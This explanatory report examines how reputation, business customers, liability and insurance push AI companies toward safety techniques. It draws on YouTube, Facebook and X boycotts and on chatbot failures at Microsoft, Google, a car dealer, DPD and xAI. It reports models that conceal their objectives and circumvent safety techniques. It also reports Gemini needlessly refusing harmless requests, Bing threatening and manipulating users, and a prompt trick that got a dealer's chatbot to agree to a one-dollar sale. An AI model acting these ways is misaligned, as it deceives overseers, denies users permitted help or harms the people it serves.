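# Reputation, business customers and legal liability as reasons AI companies adopt safety techniques

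## The commercial motives and the techniques they might pay for

AI safety techniques are the methods companies use to keep artificial intelligence systems from producing false, offensive or dangerous output, or from taking harmful actions. Some companies adopt them out of conviction, some because a law requires it, and some to avoid losing money. A chatbot that insults a customer or invents a refund policy can cause its owner to lose sales, a court case or insurance cover. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, auditing, purchasing rules and checks by investors can create powerful incentives for responsible development, though it does not claim that markets alone can protect society. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, warns that market forces may prove too weak because companies do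 not pay for some of the harm they cause.

### From developer to user

Few AI products come from a single company. A developer, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains a model. A deployer, such as an airline or a bank, puts that model into its own product, usually adding its own instructions and documents. A user then asks it a question or gives it a task. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traced these links through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations, from chip makers to sellers of finished applications. One company can have several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot, ChatGPT.

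*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Developers know their models' limitations and common failures but not how customers will use them. Deployers adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, yet they are often smaller and less technically able than developers. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults that developers or deployers have found. (The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" for what Reed and colleagues call the user, which causes some confusion in the legal literature.) The recipient, at the end of the chain, experiences the system's action but has no part in producing it. Some recipients are customers of the deployer, such as a loan applicant at a bank. Others have no dealings with any company in the chain, and harm to them is outsider harm.

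Suppose a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee and a customer loses money. If she complains, the bank refunds her, loses her account or faces a claim. The developer loses nothing unless the bank blames the model and either recovers the money from the developer or takes its business elsewhere. So the company best placed to repair the model may be the last to lose money. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a related practice in the software industry, where suppliers have sometimes shifted responsibility for managing risk to end users who lack the practical control to do it.

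### What a company can change

The available remedies differ in cost and in depth, meaning how far they alter the system's behaviour and how many products the alteration reaches.

Alignment training is the deepest of these techniques because it changes the model itself. After general training on large amounts of text, the developer trains the model further to shape its conduct. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction becomes the reward signal, a score that the main model is trained to increase. This work takes expert staff, computing power and fresh testing, so a deployer can seldom do it alone. The changes carry over to every product built on the model. For some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, *Regulating AI Agents* says that a change at this level is more reliable than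 overlapping safeguards added by each company downstream.

A guardrail restricts how a model is used without changing the model itself. It may be a filter that blocks certain words or topics, a cap on conversation length, or a standing instruction to refuse some requests. A company can often add one within hours, and it costs little to run, though a filter also blocks some harmless requests. Users may get past a guardrail by rephrasing their requests, and it doesn't benefit other deployers of the same model.

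Grounding means having the model base its answers on supplied documents. When a customer asks about refunds, the system retrieves the refund policy, adds it to the model's input and instructs the model to answer from it, sometimes with a link so the customer can check. Each question takes an extra step, and someone has to keep the documents current. Grounding reduces false statements on the subjects the documents cover, though the model can still misread them. It does little about rudeness or dangerous requests.

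Before a model is released, staff or outsiders test it by trying to provoke failures. This testing matters only if a bad result can delay the launch, so delay is a large part of the burden on the company. In the papers for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic told investors that delaying, restricting or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Tests may also become less informative. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same filing that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline.

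Monitoring after release catches problems that tests missed. The company keeps records of use, runs software that flags suspicious conversations, and pays people to review them. This protects people only if someone acts on the findings. Both the cost and the objections about privacy grow with the number of users. Monitoring is most needed for agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, because their behaviour can drift as interactions accumulate.

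The bluntest remedy is to withdraw a product, a feature or a faulty version. This can take minutes, and it stops further harm from that source until the company reverses it. The company loses more revenue the longer the withdrawal lasts, so it is tempted to bring the product back quickly, but the fault will still be there if nothing has been changed.

A company under pressure to show results by the end of the week tends to add a guardrail or withdraw the product, because retraining takes longer and its effects are harder to show. An incident can therefore lead to a real change in the product without changing the model.

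### Four channels

Commercial pressure can reach these techniques through reputation, business customers, legal liability and insurance.

When a failure is publicized, users or advertisers leave or threaten to, and managers order a repair to protect the company's reputation. Large companies worry about this. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500 index listed AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023, and PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) later put the share for 2025 at 83%. Reputation was the most common concern in the 2025 study, cited by 38% of companies, against 20% for cybersecurity (Carrier Management, 2025). But warning investors takes little effort and does not show that anyone changed a product. Reputation is also partly shared. Ortutay (2026), in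 *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry. A careful company may then suffer for a careless rival's failure, and the rival does not bear all the damage it causes.

Business customers can ask for test results, write conditions into a contract or buy from someone else before anything goes wrong. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, put such customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and Ortutay notes that a small number of them account for a large portion of it. That gives a few buyers considerable leverage over a company that already courts them by stressing safety. However, this leverage does not necessarily make models safer. Tomei and colleagues observe that some AI suppliers kept up their sales by offering unlimited indemnities, which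 are promises to cover the customer's legal costs and damages. Such an indemnity may reassure the buyer without any change to the model, but it may also give the supplier a reason to improve the model, since the supplier now pays for its failures.

A company that expects to be held liable for harm will spend on prevention up to roughly the amount it hopes to save in lawsuits and settlements. The strength of this incentive depends on whom the courts hold responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out an approach that places liability for a failure on whoever controls the layer of the system that failed. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts treat a system's safety design as evidence of the care its makers took. A filter or testing programme would then help a company defend itself in court, even if the company had no other reason to adopt it. Until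 courts settle these questions, each company in the chain can hope that another will have to pay.

Insurance turns uncertain future losses into a premium due this year. An insurer can charge careless companies more, require particular safeguards, or add an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from the policy. Tomei and colleagues point to commercial property, where owners facing higher premiums in disaster-prone areas installed new roofs, and to cyber insurance, where insurers charge less for good security and turn away applicants with poor security. AI risks are harder to price because outsiders cannot easily inspect the models, and because many businesses rely on the same few models, so one fault could bring claims from several industries at once. Insurance can also create moral hazard, since a company that no longer bears a loss has less reason to prevent it. Some losses may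 be too large for the market to cover. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

All four channels work best when the injured party does business with the company. A business whose chatbot embarrasses it can cancel the contract, and a user who gets bad advice can switch to a competitor. Someone who isn't a customer, such as the victim of a fraud written with the chatbot's help, can't put pressure on the company in this way.

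Evidence from finance suggests that misconduct damages a company's reputation much more when it harms customers or investors than when it harms third parties. Armour, Mayer and Polo (*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, 2015) studied 40 penalties that British authorities imposed on listed companies between 2001 and January 2011. The authorities then normally announced a case only when it was over, along with the fine, so investors learned everything on one day. They measured the unusual movement in the share price from the day before the announcement to the day after, subtracted fines and compensation, and treated the remainder as lost reputation. This loss averaged 2.31% of the company's market value in the 26 cases where the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. They found no significant loss in the 14 cases where it had harmed third parties, for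 instance through weak checks on money laundering, even though the fines in those cases were on average larger in proportion to the company's value.

Fourteen cases are few, and none of them concerned AI. A chatbot that helps a stalker may anger the public in a way that a late transaction report does not, and an outsider can sometimes sue. Still, the logic carries over, and a formula that Tomei and colleagues use for AI investments makes it plain:

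risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λσ(X)

Here X is the company's own financial return, E(X) its expected value, σ(X) its variability, and λ the company's dislike of risk. If a product may cause £3 million of damage to customers who will claim the money back, this risk lowers E(X) and usually raises σ(X), so a safeguard that prevents the damage has value to the company. If the same damage falls on strangers who will never recover the money, and nobody else makes the company pay, neither term changes.

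### Crediting a change to a trigger

AI companies change their products so often that some safety change will follow almost any scandal, whether or not the scandal caused it. Five tests help determine whether a scandal caused a particular change.

If an incident, lawsuit or customer demand prompted a safety change, the change should come after it, and soon enough that an ordinary release schedule doesn't explain the timing. The company's stated reason is also evidence, but it deserves less weight because a company facing a lawsuit has reason to deny that the suit prompted the change. If similar companies with no such trigger made the same change at the same time, the cause was probably common to the industry, unless they were reacting to their rival's embarrassment. Whether the change lasted shows whether the company altered its practice or waited for attention to move on.

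The remaining test is whether a law or regulator explains the change equally well. Anthropic, for example, has one safety framework to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI models, and another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that it describes as voluntary. The law is an obvious explanation for a revision to the compliance framework but a weaker one for a revision to the voluntary policy, though a company may also adopt a voluntary policy in the hope of preventing a law.

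Armour and colleagues selected their cases strictly. They began with 341 enforcement announcements and kept the 83 that concerned listed companies. They then discarded more than half of those, mostly because news of the case had leaked early, but also because the compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or other news had broken at the same time. They also checked whether share prices fell only because the companies would lose profits from the forbidden activity. Chatbot incidents are too few, and their effects too hard to separate, to be studied this way. Ragan's *More companies see new risks to reputation from AI* quotes The Conference Board's observation that a single lapse can quickly bring lost customers, sceptical investors, regulatory scrutiny and litigation, which makes it hard to tell which of these led the company to act.

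In an invented case that illustrates the tests, an appliance shop's chatbot tells a customer on 3 March that her dishwasher has a five-year warranty, when the real term is two years. Her screenshot spreads widely. On 12 March the shop grounds all warranty answers in its written terms and says that the complaint prompted the change. Two rival shops that use the same model have had no such incident and do nothing. The grounding is still in place a year later, and no law on the subject is in force or on its way, so the incident deserves most of the credit for the change.

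Changing any one of several facts would alter this conclusion. If the shop had ordered the grounding software in January, the screenshot at most sped up the launch. If both rivals added grounding in the same fortnight because the developer had just begun to offer it free, the lower price is the more likely cause. If a consumer law requiring accurate warranty information was due to take effect on 1 April, publicity and regulation explain the change about equally well, and the shop's own statement would not show which was responsible. If the shop dropped the grounding in September to save money, the incident caused a safety change that lasted six months.

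## Advertiser boycotts and safety spending at YouTube, Facebook and X

Social media companies faced commercial pressure over harmful content years before chatbot makers did. Most of their income came from advertisers, and large numbers of them stopped buying ads at about the same time on three occasions: at YouTube in 2017, at Facebook in July 2020, and at Twitter, now X, after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Company accounts show roughly what each withdrawal cost, and enough time has passed to see which changes lasted.

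### YouTube, 2017

On 9 February 2017, according to Streaming Media, The Times of London reported that ads for Mercedes-Benz, the grocer Waitrose and the charity Marie Curie were appearing on hate groups' videos. YouTube shares ad revenue with the people who post videos, so the brands were paying these groups. IBTimes UK's *Google apologises for YouTube extremist ad controversy, and vows to change ways* reported that extremist accounts may have earned around £250,000. Google, which owns YouTube, reviewed only the videos that users flagged, while people uploaded 400 hours of video every minute.

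The large withdrawals came about five weeks later. By 20 March the British government, Marks & Spencer and HSBC had suspended advertising and Google had apologised, according to Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017). AT&T and Verizon followed that week, and then Walmart, PepsiCo, Starbucks and Johnson & Johnson, which AdExchanger described as joining more than 250 others. AT&T said it would not return "until Google can ensure this won't happen again", but its statement, quoted in MarTech's *Major US brands now pulling ads from YouTube & Google*, covered only Google's "non-search platforms" and so left out search advertising, Google's main business.

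The boycott had little visible effect on reported revenue. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew 21% in the second quarter of 2017. Alphabet first published YouTube's figures in 2020, reporting that its advertising revenue rose from about $8.2 billion in 2017 to $11.2 billion in 2018. YouTube might have grown faster without the boycott.

Google nevertheless acted within days. Digital Content Next's (2017) dated list of the coverage records a second set of promises from Google on 21 March, the day after the apology. Google offered advertisers more control over where their ads ran, made it harder for hateful channels to earn money, and promised creators faster appeals. The list also includes a Wall Street Journal report from 24 March that ads were still running beside racist videos.

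In April 2017 YouTube began to require 10,000 lifetime views before a channel could carry ads, and in January 2018 it raised the requirement to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. Google also said in December 2017 that it would have more than 10,000 people working on content that broke its rules. The boycott doesn't fully explain the later measures, because a second scandal, over disturbing videos of and for children, broke in November 2017 and drove away more advertisers. In 2021 YouTube won accreditation for its advertising safeguards from the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that audits such safeguards.

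YouTube's payment threshold lasted for years, though the company has relaxed other rules. In 2023 it stopped removing false claims that fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. It had started removing them in December 2020 for political reasons, so the reversal is weak evidence of how long concessions to advertisers last.

### Facebook, July 2020

In June 2020, civil rights groups including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. The campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit, followed the police killing of George Floyd and Facebook's decision to leave up a post by President Trump about shooting looters. More than 1,000 advertisers joined, including Unilever and Verizon.

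Facebook's revenue kept growing despite the boycott. The company reported that advertising revenue in the first three weeks of July was about 10% higher than a year earlier, the same growth as in the previous quarter. Total revenue for July to September was $21.5 billion, up 22%. The pandemic had pushed shops online, which probably hid some of the boycott's damage.

On 26 June, the day Unilever joined, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the company would label newsworthy posts that broke its rules and would ban ads describing people of a particular race, religion or immigration status as a threat. Facebook then agreed to let the Media Rating Council audit its safeguards for advertisers. In July it published an audit of its record on civil rights. It had commissioned that audit in 2018, so the campaign did not cause it, though the campaign may have made the findings harder to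 ignore.

Facebook's spending on safety began before the boycott. In 2017, under criticism over Russian interference in the American election, Facebook promised to double its safety and security staff to 20,000 by the end of 2018, and it had about 35,000 before the boycott began. Political pressure explains that growth better than lost advertising does. Political change is also the most likely reason for part of the later retreat. In January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to office, the company, by then renamed Meta, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. It kept the tools that let advertisers avoid content they dislike.

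### Large and small advertisers

Having many small advertisers protected Facebook from boycotts more than its size did. It said that its 100 largest advertisers supplied 16% of its $18.7 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2020, or about $30 million each. The other 84% came from more than nine million businesses, which spent roughly $1,700 each on average. Losing one of the largest advertisers would have reduced revenue by as much as losing about 17,000 of the others.

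A large brand can decide to join a boycott in one meeting, and newspapers will report it. It can also move its budget to television or another website for a month without much harm. Small businesses can't easily organise thousands of others, and many depended on Facebook to find customers, especially in 2020. A few large buyers therefore have more leverage per customer than many small ones, and can coordinate far more easily.

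But large advertisers' leverage is limited by their combined share of revenue. Facebook's 100 largest advertisers accounted for 16% of its revenue, so their spending in July would have been about a third of that, or some 5% of the quarter's revenue. If all of them had left for the whole month, Facebook would have lost less than this, because it sells ad space by auction. When a large bidder leaves, the next bidder takes the space, usually at a lower price.

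Twitter was much more exposed to boycotts. It told investors in 2021 that about 85% of its advertising revenue came from brand advertising, which large companies buy to improve their image. An ad that appears beside a racist post defeats that purpose.

### X after October 2022

Advertisers began to leave Twitter when Musk took it private and said he would ease its content restrictions (AdNews, *Elon Musk and advertisers make up*, 2026). There is no reliable count of how many left. In a later lawsuit, X said that at least 18 members of one industry group stopped buying ads in November and December 2022, and that dozens more cut their spending. A second wave, including Apple, Disney and IBM, left in November 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a campaign group reported finding ads beside pro-Nazi content.

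This time X's advertising revenue fell by more than 60%, from $4.5 billion in 2021 to $1.73 billion in 2024. It was $2.3 billion in 2023. These figures come from the stock market listing papers of SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns X, according to MediaPost. The filing attributes a fall of $595 million in 2024 to a "loss of advertising partners" (Engadget, *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*). In Britain, where X files separate accounts, revenue fell by 66% in 2023 and by another 58% in 2024, to $39.8 million (Fortune, 2026).

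Concern about content was not the only reason X's advertising revenue fell. Musk's own posts offended some advertisers, and the advertising market was weak in late 2022. SpaceX blamed a change of advertising software for a more recent fall, from $870 million in the first half of 2025 to $710 million in the first half of 2026. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s Earnings Show Elon Wiped Out Two-Thirds Of Twitter’s Ad Business* questions that explanation, since SpaceX's finance chief also credited the new software with a small improvement between quarters. The decline is clearer over a longer period, from $1.08 billion in the second quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before the sale, to $367 million in the same quarter of 2026.

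X responded by cutting safety staff. It told Australia's online safety regulator that its trust and safety workforce, the people who write and enforce the rules on content, fell from 4,062 to 2,849 between the takeover and May 2023. The number of engineers working on safety fell from 279 to 55. Most of Twitter's staff lost their jobs in the same period, and Musk had large debts to service, so lost advertising may even have sped up the cuts. X announced a new centre with 100 moderators in January 2024, but this was days before a Senate hearing on child safety, so pressure from Congress is a more likely cause than pressure from advertisers.

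Over the same months X built new tools for advertisers, letting them keep their ads away from posts containing words they chose (December 2022) and set how much sensitive content they would tolerate (2023). Some of the money came back. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* quotes a $116 million rise in advertising revenue for 2025. X also turned to other customers. By early 2025 it was betting on AI and subscriptions, according to Fortune (2025), and its income from subscriptions and data licensing was growing much faster than its advertising income.

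Facebook made some concessions although it lost almost nothing, while X made few even though it lost most of its advertising revenue. The owner's willingness to bear the loss evidently mattered more than its size. Musk controlled a private company, blamed the decline on activists, and used an obscenity to tell departing advertisers to stay away. Public shareholders might not have tolerated this for as long, though Zuckerberg also holds most of the votes at his company.

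### Protecting the advertiser and protecting the user

The boycotts mostly produced brand safety measures, the advertising industry's term for steps that keep ads away from content that would embarrass the advertiser. Suppose a car company's ad runs on a video attacking an ethnic group. YouTube can satisfy the company by removing the ad, but viewers will still see the video. If YouTube removes the video or stops recommending it, fewer people see it, but this takes more staff time, angers some users and may reduce the time people spend on the site.

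During the YouTube boycott, Tubefilter (2017) drew the same distinction between rules on which videos may carry ads and rules on which videos YouTube allows at all. The two overlap a little, because a channel that can't earn ad money has less financial reason to make hateful videos, and reviewers hired to check ads may find material that should be removed. But committed extremists will post without being paid, and a threshold for earning ad money also takes income from harmless small channels.

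There is little evidence that any of the boycotts reduced harmful content. Facebook's own estimates suggest that hate speech fell from about 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views of content in the third quarter of 2020 to about 3 a year later. The boycott may have contributed, but Facebook first published the measure after the boycott, so there is no earlier figure for comparison, and Facebook's detection software was improving anyway. For X, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's Leadership*, analysed English-language posts from the start of 2022 to June 2023 and found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher after Musk bought the company than in the months before. They did not test the effect of the boycott. Hate speech might have risen further without it, but did not return to its earlier level after advertisers left.

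### The end of the Global Alliance for Responsible Media

Advertisers had tried to put lasting pressure on the platforms. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. Its framework listed kinds of content that no ad should support and graded the risk of other content. After the Facebook boycott, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to adopt common definitions, so they did not have to negotiate separately with hundreds of brands.

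Common standards also made the advertisers look like a cartel to critics. A committee of the US House of Representatives accused GARM and its members of organising boycotts of platforms and news organisations they disliked. In August 2024 X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that they had together withheld billions of dollars in advertising. The federation closed GARM within days, saying the allegations had drained its resources.

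On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle in Dallas dismissed X's suit over the alleged advertiser boycott because, even if X had lost revenue or cut its prices, it had not shown the kind of injury that antitrust law addresses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026). Antitrust law protects competition, and a seller can lose customers without harm to competition. JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit* reports that a similar suit by the video site Rumble was also dismissed. X also lost its suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group whose reports X blamed for driving advertisers away. The judge who dismissed that case saw it as punishment for the group's criticism, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

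The federation settled four months after winning, promising never to revive GARM or create a similar programme, according to Claims Journal's *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute* (2026). X has appealed, and the case continues against ten advertisers. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sided with X in August. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, asked the appeals court to clarify the law on antitrust injury but took no position on whether the alleged boycott had harmed competition. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have told the court that the dismissal was right. They argue that X sued only because it had lost customers to competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

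Any company may still decide on its own to stop advertising on a platform. Joint action gave the earlier boycotts much of their force, but it now exposes companies to lawsuits that are expensive even for defendants who win.

### Subscriptions and ads in AI products

An individual who pays $20 a month for a chatbot is much like one of Facebook's nine million small advertisers. One cancellation has almost no effect on the developer, and subscribers have no trade body to organise them. Unlike advertisers, subscribers use the product themselves and notice when it fails them, but they have less reason to object when it helps someone else write a fraudulent email. Business customers are closer to the large brands, particularly at Anthropic, where a few of them supply much of the revenue. A large business customer can noticeably reduce the developer's income by leaving on its own, without risking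 an antitrust suit.

In *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022) modelled a platform that chooses how much extreme content to remove. In their model, a platform funded by advertising is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but removes less content when it does. The model concerns posts written by users, whereas a chatbot's developer has more control over the text and more responsibility for it.

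Advertisers can pull their ads from chatbots that carry them, but the cheapest way to satisfy advertisers is again to move the ads. OpenAI's first rules for ads in ChatGPT kept them away from conversations about health and politics. Most conversations are also private, so a brand whose ad appears beside a dangerous answer may never find out unless the user publishes a screenshot.

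## How Microsoft, Google and xAI responded to viral chatbot failures

A chatbot's bad answer usually stays private until the user posts a screenshot, and then millions of people may see it within a day. Microsoft, Google and xAI, the Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, have all had to fix products after bad answers spread this way. Company statements and news reports give exact dates for most of the fixes, so it is easier to tell what prompted them than it was with the advertiser boycotts.

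### Microsoft's Tay and Bing chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within a day users had prompted it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), published on 25 March, Microsoft apologised and attributed the posts to a coordinated attack on a weakness it had overlooked. Before the release, Microsoft had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. Its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce had about 40 million users, which may have made the company overconfident.

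Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious users. Apart from a brief, accidental reappearance a week later, Tay never returned. Microsoft ran a successor, Zo, from December 2016 to 2019. As a guardrail, Zo refused to discuss politics or religion, even when a user mentioned them innocently.

Microsoft had much more at stake seven years later, when it opened a preview of a new Bing, its search engine, on 7 February 2023 with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users soon posted conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions the answers could become repetitive or stray from the intended tone. The likely reasons it gave were that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone.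 Microsoft thanked the people who had held two-hour sessions, and the only remedy it proposed for long chats was a tool for starting afresh.

On 16 February the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published one such session, in which the chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. Microsoft presented the cap as a response to feedback. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) linked the cap instead to the series of incidents with journalists and researchers.

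The order of events favours OnMSFT's explanation. Microsoft had described the fault days earlier without limiting anyone's use, and a user in India had complained about the chatbot's rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. Microsoft introduced the cap only after worldwide publicity, and did so within a day.

Within days, Microsoft raised the Bing chat cap to six turns per session and 60 per day (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). The company said many users wanted longer chats back, according to a statement quoted by TipRanks. It also added a counter showing how many turns remained and a choice between more precise and more creative answers. Microsoft then raised the session limit to 10 turns and later to 15 (Windows Central, *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*). On 1 June, the cap reached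 30 turns per session and 300 per day (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*).

The session limit grew sixfold in 104 days, to twice the length at which Microsoft had first found problems. Either the model had improved or Microsoft had become more willing to risk a strange conversation. *The new Bing* (April 2023), Microsoft's description of its safety work, gives some support to the first explanation. Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 with OpenAI in the late summer of 2022, using red teams, groups of experts who try to provoke harmful answers. It also built an automated test for the new Bing. Staff wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, a program played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results under guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely matched people's. Microsoft repeated its measurements whenever it changed the product, and added new problems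 to the tests as users found them.

This is a deeper change than a cap, but Roose's article explains little of it, since much of the testing came before the launch. In addition, the measures Microsoft names address harmful content, unsupported statements and attempts to get around the safeguards, rather than a chatbot professing love. Microsoft called that problem "conversational drift". To address it, the document lists the limit on turns and says only that the company was evaluating other approaches.

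The embarrassment did not obviously hurt Bing. Microsoft said in March 2023 that the search engine had passed 100 million daily users for the first time. Microsoft had capped the length of conversations for commercial reasons, but it also had a commercial reason to relax the cap, because some customers wanted long conversations.

### Google's Bard, Gemini and AI Overviews

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before the new Bing appeared. In an advertisement, Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had taken the first ones in 2004. On 8 February, after journalists pointed out the mistake, shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8%, erasing about $100 billion of its market value.

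Investors had reasons to sell besides the one false sentence that people often blame for that loss. Microsoft had just demonstrated a rival to Google's main business, and a Google event in Paris on the day the shares fell offered little new. Shareholders who fear that Google is falling behind want it to release products sooner, which leaves less time for testing. The shares had regained their earlier price by May.

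Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and pointed to its programme of outside "trusted testers". It had already announced that programme on 6 February, along with Bard itself, so the mistake did not prompt it. Bard opened to the public in Britain and the United States on 21 March, six weeks after the advertisement, so any delay caused by the embarrassment was short.

The next failure resulted from an attempt to avoid earlier ones. In early February 2024, Google let users of its chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, create images of people. About three weeks later, users discovered that Gemini could depict Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian, while it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, and published an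 explanation the next day.

Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, such as producing violent or sexually explicit pictures or depictions of real people. Google had also tuned it to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive.

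Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google wanted variety in its generated images because it has users all over the world. He did not cite embarrassment as a reason, but critics had complained for years that image generators drew mostly white men when asked for a lawyer or a chief executive, and OpenAI had altered its generator in 2022 to produce more varied people. In 2015, Google's photo service had labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Google responded by removing the label, and eight years later the service still would not identify a gorilla. A company that fears one kind of criticism can evidently change its product in ways that draw another kind, particularly when it tests mainly for the earlier failure.

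Google's chatbot could not generate images of people for about six months. Google had promised to test the feature extensively before restoring it, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in late February that the company would improve its launch procedures and red-teaming. On 28 August 2024 Google began to restore the feature with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first for paying users writing in English. The restored feature still did not produce lifelike images of identifiable people or any images of children. Google kept a popular feature off the market for longer than any other company in this section while it worked on the underlying fault, and it could do so because it earned its money from search advertising.

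In May 2024 Google gave all American users AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and Google shows above the ordinary search results. Within days people were sharing an overview that recommended glue to keep cheese on pizza and another that advised eating rocks. Liz Reid, then head of search, responded on 30 May, according to PPC Land's history of the feature.

Google's *AI Overviews*, the post containing that reply, attributes the errors more to the sources than to the model. Hardly anyone had searched for how many rocks to eat, so the web had almost no serious content on the question. The overview repeated the one satirical article available, which a geological software company had republished. The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum. Both answers were nonsense even though grounding had worked as designed and based them on real documents.

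Google had tested the feature before launch with red teams, samples of typical searches and a share of live traffic. Samples of typical searches do not contain questions that nobody asks, and the attention encouraged users to invent more of them. The company said it had since made more than a dozen technical improvements. It built better detection of nonsensical questions, limited satire and humour as sources, and restricted forum posts where they might give misleading advice. It also stopped showing overviews for some kinds of search where they had not helped, and tightened the rules for health. These changes control when an overview appears or what it draws on. Google did not mention retraining the model, though it listed only some of its changes.

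These guardrails were broader than a block on the word "glue". Google said it had aimed them at whole classes of search. It also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in seven million of the unique searches that produced one. At that rate, a billion different searches with overviews could still include up to about 143 violations. The measure covers obscene or potentially harmful answers, so it leaves out many that are only wrong.

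Google never withdrew the feature. It extended overviews to more countries and by late 2025 was showing advertisements in them. In January 2026 the Guardian reported misleading overviews on medical subjects, including the normal range for liver blood tests. Google removed the overviews for some of those searches, but slightly different wordings of the same questions still produced them. Courts have since had to consider false statements in overviews too. As far as anyone outside Google can tell, the fixes of May 2024 remained in use, but they did not prevent a more serious version of the same problem twenty months later.

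### A parcel company and a car dealer

Companies that deploy another company's model can seldom retrain it, so they have fewer ways to respond to a failure. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California dealer, told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to agree to sell him a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for one dollar. Fullpath, a software supplier, had provided the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. The dealer did not sell him the car, and the chatbot disappeared from its site after screenshots of the conversation spread.

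On 18 January 2024, a customer of the parcel delivery company DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. The customer, who was in London, had been unable to find out where his parcel was. DPD said that an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and that it had immediately switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

The easiest remedy for both companies was to remove the chatbot, since customers could still telephone or write, but this did not help other businesses that had bought a similar product. The dealer's case may have been more instructive than DPD's, because Fullpath supplied many dealers and had reason to protect all of them.

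### Grok's antisemitic posts

Musk had marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions its rivals refused. On 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Late on 7 July, California time, xAI released an update that, according to The Independent, was meant to make Grok less "woke" than its competitors. Over the next 16 hours Grok praised Hitler on X, repeated antisemitic claims and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. As Google had with Gemini, xAI overcorrected for a perceived bias.

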